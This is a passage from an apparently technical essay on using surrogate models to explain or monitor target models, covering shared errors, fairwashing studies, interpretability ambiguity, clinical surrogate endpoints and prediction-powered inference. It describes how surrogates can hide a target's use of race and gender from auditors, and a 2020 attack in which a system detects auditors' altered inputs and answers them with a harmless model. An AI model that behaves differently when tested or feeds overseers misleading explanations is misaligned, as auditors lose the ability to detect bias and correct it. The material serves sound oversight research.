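Shared errors count in a surrogate's favour if the aim is to imitate the target, but they are a danger to an overseer who compares the two models to catch the target's mistakes. Distillation makes shared errors more likely. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), a study of models that classify sprays of particles from collisions, found that students inherited the particular mistakes of their own teachers.

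The overseer has to check a random sample of the agreeing cases against the truth to find shared errors. In the tests by Cruz Filho and colleagues, the language-model student let through 1,683 of 5,761 harmful prompts and its teacher let through 1,520, so anywhere from 0 to 1,520 prompts may have got past both.

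## Does agreement on outputs show that the explanation is right?

Apart from random variation, a surrogate that works in exactly the same way as its target gives the same output on every input, so a single disagreement proves that the two procedures differ somewhere. Agreement doesn't prove that they are the same, because two different procedures can give the same outputs on every input that anyone has tested.

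Matching outputs are necessary only if the claim covers the whole mechanism. Two language models might find the relevant sentence in a document in the same way but draw different conclusions from it. Their answers would differ, but a finding about how one model locates the sentence would still hold for the other.

### Two features that always go together

Suppose that every foreign payment in a bank's test set is over €5,000 and every domestic payment is smaller. The target flags foreign payments, while the surrogate flags payments over €5,000:

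| Payment | In the test set? | Target | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign, over €5,000 | Yes | Flag | Flag |
| Domestic, smaller | Yes | No flag | No flag |
| Foreign, smaller | No | Flag | No flag |
| Domestic, over €5,000 | No | No flag | Flag |

Agreement is 100% and kappa is 1. Testing on more payments of the same two kinds wouldn't reveal the difference. But once customers start sending small amounts abroad, the surrogate will miss all of those payments.

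An overseer can tell the two rules apart by changing one feature while holding the other fixed. For example, changing a €100 payment's destination from domestic to foreign changes the target's output but not the surrogate's.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, use a similar example to prove that a surrogate with perfect fidelity can mislead. Two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, always have the same value. The target outputs 1 when $x_2 \ge 0$, and the surrogate outputs 1 when $x_1 \ge 0$. If the target shouldn't use $x_2$, the surrogate makes the target's rule look acceptable.

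Real features are rarely identical, but a combination of permitted features can often replace a forbidden one. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove an approximate version. If a model without the forbidden features can nearly reproduce the target, and a readable surrogate that also omits them can closely imitate this model, then the surrogate has high fidelity to the target.

### Surrogates that hide what the target uses

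Lakkaraju and Bastani used US court data on about 32,000 defendants released on bail to test whether such surrogates mislead people. They first asked 47 law students which features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often chose previous jail terms and failures to appear in court.

The researchers then built a target that did the opposite. It used race and gender and ignored the two features that the students wanted. They also built three surrogates of it, and showed each of 41 students either the target's own rules or one surrogate. The students answered whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it:

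| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Used | Not used | 100% | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | Not used | Not used | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second surrogate | Used | Used | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third surrogate | Not used | Used | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the differences are large. The students trusted the target when they couldn't see that it used race and gender, even though the researchers warned them the explanations were only correlational. When six other participants could ask for different views of the target, including how it treated each race, only one trusted it.

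The third surrogate hid the target's use of race, but it couldn't hide a large difference between groups in how often the target called defendants risky. It disagreed with the target on only 1.8% of defendants, which is too few to change the rate for a large group by much.

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) built surrogates that also hide the difference in outcomes. Their algorithm searches for short lists of rules that match the target while treating two groups more equally than the target does. One target was a random forest that predicted high incomes from US census data. Its rate of positive predictions differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. For the chosen surrogate, the difference was 5.8 points and the fidelity was 90.8%. An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature in the target and the least important in the surrogate.

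A surrogate with high fidelity can still change a difference between groups, because a few disagreements are enough to do so. If the smaller group makes up a third of the people, changing the answer for 7.2% of that group, or 2.4% of everyone, is enough to reduce the difference by 7.2 points.

In a follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) fitted surrogates to several kinds of target on four datasets. The surrogates were less than half as unfair as their targets, yet fidelity exceeded 92% for income, 96% for responses to bank marketing, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit default. Fidelity was similar for people outside the group used to build the surrogate, so testing on new people wouldn't expose the manipulation. The team suggests finding the full range of unfairness among high-fidelity surrogates. If that range is wide, one fair-looking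 surrogate is weak evidence that the target is fair.

Recent work still offers no method that rules out fairwashing in general. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes a difference in fidelity between groups as a possible warning sign, but any imperfect surrogate will show some difference. A review, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), reports a proof that fairwashing is possible even when the target's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations made afterwards. An auditor who has those predictions should therefore compare the groups' rates without a surrogate.

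### Comparing responses to a change

A stronger test makes the same change for both models and compares how their outputs respond. Write $x'$ for the input $x$ after a change, such as a new destination for a payment or a deleted sentence in a text. The target's response is $f(x)-f(x')$ and the surrogate's is $g(x)-g(x')$. The difference between these responses is

$$[g(x)-g(x')]-[f(x)-f(x')] = [g(x)-f(x)]-[g(x')-f(x')]$$

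The right side contains only the gaps between the two models' outputs, one for the original input and one for the changed input. If the surrogate's score is within 0.1 of the target's on both inputs, their responses to the change differ by at most 0.2. The test therefore measures output agreement on a wider set of inputs, with any constant bias cancelled. The added inputs separate features that usually occur together. The test can't distinguish two procedures that give the same output on every possible input, such as two methods of sorting a list.

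In the framework of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, such tests are causal questions about the target network. If even the best explanation of some type has a large average error on these questions, that type doesn't suit the network.

This test requires running the target on chosen inputs, so logs of past outputs aren't enough. Probabilities are more useful than labels because most small changes don't alter a model's answer.

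Researchers can also compare explanations of the two models. A guide from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, suggests checking how much the target's and surrogate's most important features overlap on the same input. Another option is to compare counterfactuals, which are similar inputs that would get a different answer. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) checked both individual predictions and the overlap of the most important connections in each graph. It found substantial overlap and concluded that the surrogate preserves the target's "reasoning logic". Overlap alone doesn't show this, because two models can use the same connections but combine them differently.

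### When open language models stand in for closed ones

The largest comparison of this kind for language models, by Chlenski and colleagues at Meta, covers eleven models: four sizes of Qwen 2.5, four Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They ran five themselves and accessed the other six through interfaces that return probabilities. All eleven date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current models.

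For a question with two possible answers, each model's output is the log-odds of "true" against "false", written $\ell(x)$. The researchers then deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt, which contains the instructions, a passage and the question. The attribution of sentence $i$ is the resulting change:

$$a_i(x)=\ell(x)-\ell(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without that sentence. A large positive attribution means that the sentence pushed the model towards "true".

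For each pair of models, the squared correlation of their log-odds over all prompts measures agreement on predictions. The squared correlation of their attributions over all deleted sentences measures agreement on what drives those predictions. These are the medians over the 55 pairs:

| Benchmark | Task | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a true-or-false question about a passage | 0.72 | 0.45 |
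| RACE | Answer a reading question with four options | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| ANLI, three levels of difficulty | Decide whether a statement follows from a text | 0.44–0.53 | 0.27–0.31 |
| WinoGrande | Choose which of two words fits a gap | 0.22 | 0.15 |

(RACE and ANLI have more than two answers, so their figures come from a generalisation of r-squared and aren't directly comparable with the others.)

Models therefore seem to agree on the answer much more than on the reasons for it. Chlenski and colleagues drew this conclusion firmly in an earlier abstract, where they wrote that agreement on predictions "substantially overstates" agreement on behaviour, but they qualified it in the latest version, from November 2026.

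A mix of prompts with different correct answers, such as obviously legitimate and obviously fraudulent payments, can by itself produce a high correlation between two models' log-odds. Suppose each model's log-odds average 2 when the correct answer is "true" and −2 when it is "false", and vary independently around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. With equal numbers of both answers, the correlation is 4/5, so r-squared is 0.64. Yet among prompts with the same correct answer, the correlation is zero. Attributions avoid this problem because subtracting one log-odds from another cancels the difference in averages.

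For the 30 pairs of an open and a closed model, the median prediction r-squared was 0.67 over all BoolQ prompts, but 0.43 when the correct answer was "true" and 0.33 when it was "false". Much of the original match was therefore agreement on the answer and not on how strongly the evidence supported it. The medians over all 55 pairs show the same thing:

| BoolQ prompts | Predictions | Attributions | Pairs in which predictions agree more |
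|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 | 55 of 55 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 | 52 of 55 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 | 19 of 55 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 | 3 of 55 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 | 2 of 55 |

The last two rows don't prove that models agree more on reasons than on answers. When both models correctly answer "true", all their log-odds are positive, and this narrower range lowers the correlation. Chlenski and colleagues present these rows only as a diagnostic and warn that the two measures are on different scales. The attribution scores are more informative on their own than when compared with the log-odds correlations.

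To judge whether 0.45 is high, the team estimated how much the models' attributions could agree if the models did not respond to what a sentence says. They shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position in the prompt, the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. After shuffling, r-squared was still 0.175, mostly because deleting the question moves any model away from its answer. For passage sentences alone, r-squared was 0.40 with the real attributions and 0.017 with the shuffled ones. The models respond similarly to the content of a passage, but one model's attributions do not explain more than half of the variation in the other's.

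Noise in the closed models accounts for almost none of this. When the team ran every model five more times, GPT-4o's attributions correlated at 0.95 between runs. Even for the noisiest pair, r-squared could have reached at least 0.91.

These squared correlations ignore bias and scale. Chlenski and colleagues intended this because models use very different ranges of log-odds. GPT-4.1's can exceed 30 in magnitude, while the eight-billion-parameter Llama model's stay below 10, so raw differences would largely reflect these ranges. The scores are suitable for testing whether two models rely on the same sentences, but even a perfect score wouldn't let an overseer determine how much a deletion changes the target's probability.

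### Which explanations carry over?

Average agreement hides large differences between prompts. Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters was the best open surrogate for GPT-4o. On the one-third of BoolQ prompts where Qwen's answer depended most on a single passage sentence, that sentence was also the most influential one for GPT-4o 82% of the time. A randomly picked sentence would have matched 29% of the time, and the sentence sharing the most words with the question would have matched 63% of the time. On the other prompts, Qwen's most influential sentence matched GPT-4o's only 47% of the time.

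An overseer can make this split without access to the target, since it requires only Qwen's attributions. Splitting by Qwen's confidence is not a substitute, because across the six closed models the median match was 57% on the third of prompts where Qwen was most confident and 61% on the rest.

The surrogate is least helpful for explaining the target's mistakes. On the prompts where Qwen relied most on one sentence, the match fell to 40–49%, depending on the target, when the target was wrong and Qwen was right. When both gave the same wrong answer, it was 66–80%.

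Agreement also depends on the kind of change. When the team deleted single words instead of sentences, the median attribution r-squared on BoolQ fell from 0.45 to 0.17. In another experiment, they replaced the instructions at the start of ANLI prompts. The r-squared between GPT-4o's and GPT-4.1's predictions under the new instructions was 0.84, but the r-squared between the shifts that these instructions caused was about 0.1. A surrogate that predicts the effect of deleting a sentence may therefore not predict the effect of new instructions.

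Agreement on predictions still helps in choosing a surrogate. Across the 55 pairs, its rank correlation with agreement on attributions was 0.94. Someone choosing among many open models could compare predictions first and then test attributions for the best few.

### How changing the input can mislead

A prompt with a missing sentence may be unlike anything the models normally receive. Agreement on such a prompt is therefore weaker evidence about normal inputs, as is agreement on Burger's impossible census records.

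Deleting one thing at a time can also miss information that appears twice. If two sentences in a passage both contain the answer, deleting either one may not change the model's output. A model that uses the passage would then look the same as one that ignores it. Deleting both sentences would distinguish the two models, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the length of the text.

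Limited access creates another gap, because the interfaces in the Meta study returned at most 19 probabilities per answer. When a closed model was nearly certain, the other answer could be missing from the list. Chlenski and colleagues left those cases out, which typically removed a quarter of the deletions for pairs that included GPT-4.1. The removed deletions were the ones where a closed model was most confident.

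Finally, a dishonest developer can build a target that behaves differently under test. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a 2020 attack in which a detector for artificial inputs sends an auditor's altered inputs to a harmless model and real people's data to a biased one. The system then looks fair according to LIME and to SHAP, another common method for finding important features. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack and found that a measure called AXE always scored the correct explanation above the false ones. An overseer can also compare real inputs that differ in the feature of interest but are otherwise similar, which the detector should not flag because they are not artificial.

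### Changing internal states

If two procedures give the same output on every possible input, only their internal workings can distinguish them. But comparing those workings is not enough. Chlenski and colleagues found that the open models had very similar attention patterns (median r-squared 0.90), which are the weights a model uses to combine information from different parts of a text. Yet these patterns explained only 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions.

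Researchers can instead change an internal state and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Suppose a small network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to calculate it is "A or B, but not both". To test whether certain neurons hold the value of "A or B", researchers run the network on the inputs 0 and 1, where both that value and the output are 1. They then replace the state of those neurons with their state from a run on 0 and 0. If the explanation is right, the output should change to 0. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such replacements that produce the predicted output.

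This test requires reading and overwriting the target's internal states, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. Even a perfect score doesn't single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Two different XOR algorithms both scored perfectly on the same network, with 159 ways of matching the algorithms' steps to neurons. When they searched for circuits instead, they found 85 that reproduced the network's outputs perfectly, each with hundreds of possible interpretations on average.

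These counts overstate the number of different explanations, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. The networks are also tiny, and training them on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. But the result for the two algorithms still shows that passing this test doesn't prove that a network uses a particular procedure.

Agreement on outputs doesn't show that the explanation is right, partly because a replacement can activate a pathway that is inactive in normal use. The network then gives the predicted output by a route it doesn't usually take. Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute over this. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that such explanations can misrepresent the mechanism, and Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that they still help people predict and control the network. Both can be right, because overseers need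 explanations for different purposes. An explanation that helps with prediction and control may be enough for an overseer who wants to change the target's behaviour, but one who wants to know whether the target normally follows a dangerous rule needs an explanation that gets the mechanism right.

The conclusion can also depend on how researchers search for a mechanism. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for the circuit behind indirect object identification in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in the network's early layers and 44% in its late layers.

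The circuits also behaved differently, with a kappa of 0.015 between them, so they weren't alternative descriptions of one procedure. Some of the disagreement came from comparing small circuits with large ones. Among circuits of the same size, two searches picked different layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for connections drawn at random. The searches found some real structure, but two auditors using the same software with different reasonable settings could still give an overseer contradictory accounts of the same network.

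## When is an aggregate match enough?

A surrogate can correctly answer a question about a count or a rate even if it disagrees with the target on many inputs. For example, a bank deciding how many people to hire to review next month's held payments needs to know how many payments its model will hold, not which ones. A developer checking whether a new version of a chatbot refuses more requests than the old one needs only the two refusal rates.

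### The case for comparing rates

Rates are much less noisy than individual outputs. Suppose a target answers "yes" to each of 1,000 questions with 70% probability. Two runs would match on only about 58% of the questions, but in 95% of runs the share of "yes" answers would lie between 67% and 73%. A surrogate with the same probabilities would produce a similar share, but its per-example agreement would look poor to anyone who hadn't measured how often two runs of the target match.

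Comparing rates doesn't require paired records either. A company may publish how often its model refuses requests but keep the requests private because they contain customers' data. Two research groups can compare rates from separate studies if they tested the same kind of inputs. If a developer has withdrawn a model, its published rates may be all that's left to compare.

A match between two rates may not last. Suppose the bank's model flags 70 foreign and 30 domestic payments, while the surrogate flags 30 foreign and 70 domestic ones, so both flag 100. If the number of foreign payments doubles and each model still flags the same share of each kind, the bank's model will flag 170 and the surrogate 130. A bank that relied on the surrogate would then hire about a quarter too few reviewers.

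High per-example agreement within each group would have prevented this, because two models' flag rates can't differ by more than the share of inputs on which the models disagree. Without paired records, the bank could still have compared the models' flag rates separately for foreign and domestic payments. A match on the overall rate is enough only while the mix of inputs stays the same.

### Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials

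Medical researchers have long faced a version of this problem. A cancer trial can take many years to show whether a drug helps patients live longer, so researchers often measure something they can observe sooner, such as whether tumours shrink. They call this a surrogate endpoint, but "marker" is less confusing here because the endpoint is a measurement on a patient, not a model.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set a strict standard. A test of whether the treatment affects the marker must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Write $Z$ for the treatment, $S$ for the marker and $T$ for the true outcome. The main criterion is then

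$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

The main criterion is that, among patients with the same marker value, the outcome must not depend on which treatment they received. The marker must also help predict the outcome. Tumour shrinkage fails the main criterion if one of the drugs has fatal side effects, because the tumour doesn't cause those deaths.

Prentice stressed that a marker is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when comparing two blood pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

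The criterion is hard to verify because researchers have to show that the treatment has no remaining effect once they account for the marker, and a small trial can easily miss an effect that exists. In 1992, Freedman and colleagues proposed estimating the proportion of the treatment's effect that the marker explains. This estimate isn't really a proportion, because it can exceed 100%. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) reports a value of 134% for two ovarian cancer trials.

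*Criteria for the validation of surrogate endpoints in randomized experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) had already suggested two separate measures instead. One is the association between marker and outcome among patients who received the same treatment. The other compares the treatment's effect on the outcome with its effect on the marker. The 2000 paper extended the second measure to many trials. In the simplest version, the across-trial R-squared is the squared correlation between $\alpha_i$, the treatment's effect on the marker in trial $i$, and $\beta_i$, its effect on the outcome in that trial.

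### Why the across-trial association matters

In a new trial, researchers observe the effect on the marker, $\alpha_0$, and want to predict the effect on the outcome, $\beta_0$. They can fit a line to the pairs of effects from earlier trials and read off the prediction. The variance that remains around this line is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\beta)\,(1-R^2_{\text{trial}})$$

This formula doesn't include the association between marker and outcome in individual patients. A single earlier trial isn't enough, however many patients it had, because it gives only one pair of effects.

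Buyse and colleagues tested whether time to disease progression could replace survival as the outcome in ovarian cancer trials. They had only four trials, so they split the two largest by treatment centre, which gave 50 units. The R-squared was 0.94 across units and 0.89 among individual patients, and they concluded that time to progression was a valid surrogate. But some centres had very few patients. Chance differences between small groups affect both progression and survival, which can raise the correlation between the estimated effects. A model that allows for this gave a similar R-squared of 0.95, but with a standard error of 0.10 instead of 0.02. All the units also compared the same two drug combinations, so they provide little evidence about other drugs.

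A marker can work well for individual patients and fail across trials. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from breast cancer, where some patients who take drugs before surgery have no cancer left when the surgeon operates. In an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no cancer left had less than half the risk of relapse or death at any given time that the others had (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet across trials, drugs that cleared the cancer in more patients didn't predictably reduce relapses (R-squared 0.03, 95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25).

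Buyse and colleagues give three general explanations for such failures. A drug may affect survival in ways that bypass the marker, for example through side effects. Patients with milder disease may do better on both the marker and the outcome, which makes the two correlate even if changing the marker does nothing to the outcome. Doctors may also treat patients more aggressively after a poor result on the marker, which can cancel the difference between the original treatments.

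The second explanation applies directly to models. If the same photographs are hard for two networks, their answers will be correlated even if the networks would respond differently to further training.

Even a perfect correlation among individuals isn't enough to make a marker a valid surrogate. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) explains why with two straight lines, one for each treatment. Suppose the outcome is a risk score that always equals the marker under the old drug and twice the marker under the new one. If the new drug lowers the average marker from 10 to 8, the average risk rises from 10 to 16. The marker predicts risk perfectly within each group, but comparing the drugs by their average marker would favor the more harmful one.

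### The CAST trial

Something similar happened in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved both drugs because of this effect.

CAST tested whether suppressing the beats prevented deaths. The researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients, then randomly assigned the 1,727 whose extra beats a drug had suppressed to continue with an active drug or receive a placebo. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died after an average of ten months, compared with 22 of 725 on the corresponding placebos. The researchers stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs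 and 26 among 743 on placebo.

The marker, extra heartbeats, predicted deaths in patients. The drugs reduced the extra beats but more than doubled the death rate. CAST doesn't prove that extra beats are harmless or that markers never work, and its result applies only to the treatments and patients it covered. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review, argues that doctors have wrongly extended the warning about flecainide to heart conditions that the trial didn't study.

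Some markers pass the across-trial test. In early HER2-positive breast cancer, Buyse and colleagues report an R-squared of 0.85 between treatment effects on disease-free survival (the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies) and effects on overall survival, after excluding one outlying trial. Using this marker could halve the length of a trial.

### What this would require for models

The clinical work supports one way of validating a model surrogate with aggregates. Researchers would change both models in the same way, for example by giving them new instructions or training them further on the same data, and record how much each model's average output shifts. Each change corresponds to a clinical trial. Correlated accuracies across several tasks aren't this kind of evidence, because switching tasks doesn't change the models.

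Here are invented results for eight changes, in percentage points of the refusal rate:

| Change | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | −6 | −4 | −3 | −1 | 0 | +2 | +4 | +8 |
| Target | −4 | −3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +5 |

The R-squared is 0.96. If a ninth change lowers the surrogate's refusal rate by five points, the fitted line predicts a 3.1-point drop in the target's, with a 95% prediction interval from 1.3 to 4.9. A developer could reasonably use this to decide which changes are worth trying on the target, without knowing whether the two models refuse the same requests.

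The developer would need many changes, since any two points lie exactly on a line and would give an R-squared of 1. The changes would also have to be independent, and eight rewordings of one instruction are closer to one change than to eight. Each rate would have to come from enough inputs that chance variation doesn't drive the correlation, as it might have in the small ovarian cancer centres.

The ninth change would also have to resemble the first eight. If the first eight were all new instructions, they would be weak evidence about a ninth that involved further training. Even a well-tested relationship can weaken over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, the across-trial R-squared between effects on progression and effects on survival was 0.98 in ten early trials and 0.46 in a later analysis of 22. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the growing choice of treatments after progression can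 weaken the relationship.

*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* notes that medicine seldom has enough trials to use the across-trial method routinely. Researchers who study models can use it more easily because they can test dozens of changes on a pair of models in a short time. But they must run the target on many inputs after each change, and by then they usually have the paired outputs needed to measure per-example agreement as well. The across-trial method is most useful when the target's developer releases only totals.

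A surrogate model and its target also produce the same kind of output, so close agreement both before and after a change guarantees that their flag rates move by similar amounts. Medical researchers don't have that guarantee, because tumour size and patient survival are measured in different units. But as in the breast cancer trials, agreement measured only before a change doesn't show whether the two models will respond to it alike.

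### Estimating a rate from both models

Per-example agreement matters even to someone who only wants a rate. Suppose the target takes much more compute to run than the surrogate. An overseer could run only the target, on a small random sample, which gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate of the flag rate. Or the overseer could run the surrogate on every example and use its flag rate, which is precise but may be biased.

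Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. The overseer runs the surrogate on a large sample of $N$ inputs, and runs both models on a separate random sample of $n$ inputs from the same population. The estimate of the target's average is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g(x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\right)$$

where $f$ is the target and $g$ the surrogate. The first term is the surrogate's average and the second corrects its bias. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator". Researchers also apply it to the grading of chatbots, as in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). There, human graders take the target's place and an automatic grader the surrogate's.

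The estimate is unbiased however bad the surrogate is, provided that nobody fitted the surrogate to the sampled inputs. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f-g)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{N}$$

When $N$ is very large, the second term is negligible. Without the surrogate, the variance would be $\mathrm{Var}(f)/n$, so the surrogate helps only if the differences between the models vary less than the target's outputs.

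$\mathrm{Var}(f-g)$ is the square of the standard deviation that Bland and Altman use for their limits of agreement, so a constant bias doesn't affect it. In the invented example of ten payments, the surrogate's log-odds were too high by 0.8 on average, but the differences had a variance of 0.26, compared with 6.1 for the target's log-odds. With that surrogate, an overseer would need about 4% as many target outputs to estimate the target's average log-odds with the same precision.

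By contrast, the surrogate in the rare-flag example has exactly the right flag rate but shares only 40 of the target's 100 flags in 10,000 inputs. The difference $f-g$ is 1 on 60 inputs, −1 on another 60 and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 120/10,000, or 0.012. The target's variance is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. Correcting this surrogate's average therefore gives a less precise estimate than using the target outputs alone. With 1,000 target outputs, the margin of error is about 0.68 percentage points with the surrogate and 0.62 without it. When both models flag 1% of inputs, the surrogate has to share at least 51 of the 100 flags before the correction helps.

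In this case, the surrogate's uncorrected rate would have been a perfect estimate. But the overseer can't know that without running the target to collect evidence about its current rate.

### Giving the surrogate less weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, reduce the problem by multiplying the surrogate's outputs by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i) + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g(x_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i)\right)$$

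A weight of 1 gives the original estimate, and a weight of 0 ignores the surrogate. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, the best weight is $\mathrm{Cov}(f,g)/\mathrm{Var}(g)$, and the variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)\,(1-\rho^2)}{n}$$

where $\rho$ is the input-by-input correlation between the two models' outputs. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this into a rule of thumb: the surrogate reduces the number of target outputs needed by a fraction of about $\rho^2$. In the rare-flag example, $\rho$ is 0.394, so the saving is about 16%. (When the two flag rates are equal, $\rho$ is the same as Cohen's kappa.)

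The table compares this surrogate with two others for the same target, which flags 100 inputs in 10,000. The percentages are changes in variance relative to using the target's outputs alone:

| Surrogate's flags | Flags shared with target | Plain correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | +21% | −16% |
| 100 | 90 | −80% | −81% |
| 300 | 90 | +118% | −26% |

The surrogate in the last row flags three times as many inputs as the target. With the best weight, it still helps estimate the target's flag rate more than the surrogate in the first row, whose rate matches exactly. The correction removes any error in a surrogate's average, so only agreement with the target on individual inputs helps.

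In practice, the overseer must estimate the best weight from the same small set of target outputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote that their method's confidence intervals "always improve" on those from the target's outputs alone, but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that this guarantee holds only for large samples. They analyse a version that splits the sample in half and uses each half to set the weight for the other. If the outputs are normally distributed, this version helps only when the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n/2-2}$.

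At a correlation of 0.394, that requires fewer than 20 target outputs. Rare flags require many more. For the rare-flag example, the general formula that Mani and colleagues derive gives a threshold of about 700 target outputs, because a sample of that size contains only about three flags that both models share. With 1,000 outputs, the variance falls by about 5% rather than 16%. Skipping the split avoids some of this loss but biases the estimate and can make the confidence intervals too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20 labelled examples, such intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

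Chen and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no outputs and large random samples, $\rho^2$ is the largest possible saving when the surrogate's answers are the only extra information. The overseer can do better by choosing which inputs to run through the target. In the rare-flag example, a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten inputs that the surrogate flags. Using 60 flagged inputs and 940 unflagged ones instead, and weighting the results accordingly, would cut the variance by about a third.

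The same reasoning applies to estimating how much a change to the target shifts its average. Chen and colleagues show that if the overseer runs both models on each input before and after the change, the reduction in runs needed depends on the correlation between the shifts in the two models' outputs, which can be much lower than the correlation between the outputs themselves. Chlenski and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 new instructions. The r-squared between the two models' predictions was 0.84, but the resulting shifts were so weakly correlated that using one model to help estimate the other's average shift would reduce the runs needed by only about a tenth.

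## How many inputs are needed, and what should count as passing?

A surrogate is good enough for a particular use if it differs from the target too little to change the decision at stake. Researchers therefore have to choose a margin, the largest acceptable difference, before they can work out how many inputs to test.

### Setting the margin

A surrogate's missed flags and false flags need separate margins because they have different consequences. Suppose the bank's model holds 200 of 20,000 payments a day, and the bank runs a surrogate first so that it can warn the customers. If its staff can handle ten complaints a day from customers who got no warning, the surrogate may miss at most 5% of the payments the model holds. If the bank can tolerate 40 needless warnings a day, the surrogate may flag at most about 0.2% of the 19,800 payments the model lets through.

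When many people face the same decision, they can share a margin. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives the example of generic drugs. A generic counts as equivalent to the original drug if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of its average level in the body to the original's lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

Interpretability researchers have no such convention. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared two kinds of probe, which are small models that read information from a network's internal states. It set a margin of 0.03 for the difference between their correlation scores, twice the tolerance of 0.015 from its own measurements. This makes the test reproducible, but readers still have to judge whether a difference of 0.03 would matter to them.

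When there is no practical basis for a margin, Lakens (2017) suggests in *Equivalence Tests* using the smallest effect that the study is large enough to detect. A smaller study then gets a more lenient margin, so passing gives less assurance to an overseer who has to rely on the surrogate.

Researchers who choose a margin after seeing the results can stretch it to fit them. Gerke (2020), in *Reporting Standards for a Bland–Altman Agreement Analysis*, found broad consensus that researchers should set acceptable limits of agreement in advance, but acknowledged that this hadn't been done for the paper's own example. In that example, two sets of measurements of a heart chamber's area had limits of agreement of about ±2.4 cm², for an average area of 24 cm², and Gerke had to judge afterwards whether that was close enough.

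### Why a non-significant difference isn't agreement

Suppose a researcher tests 50 inputs. The target alone flags five of them and the surrogate alone flags two. McNemar's test gives 1.3, below the 3.84 needed for significance, so the researcher reports that the flag rates "did not differ". But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4 to 16 percentage points, so the data are compatible with equal rates and also with a large gap.

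Using fewer inputs also makes this kind of test easier to pass, because a real difference is less likely to reach significance.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) warned doctors about this mistake, and Tomek and colleagues still described it as widespread in 2026. Lakens found 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

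### The equivalence test

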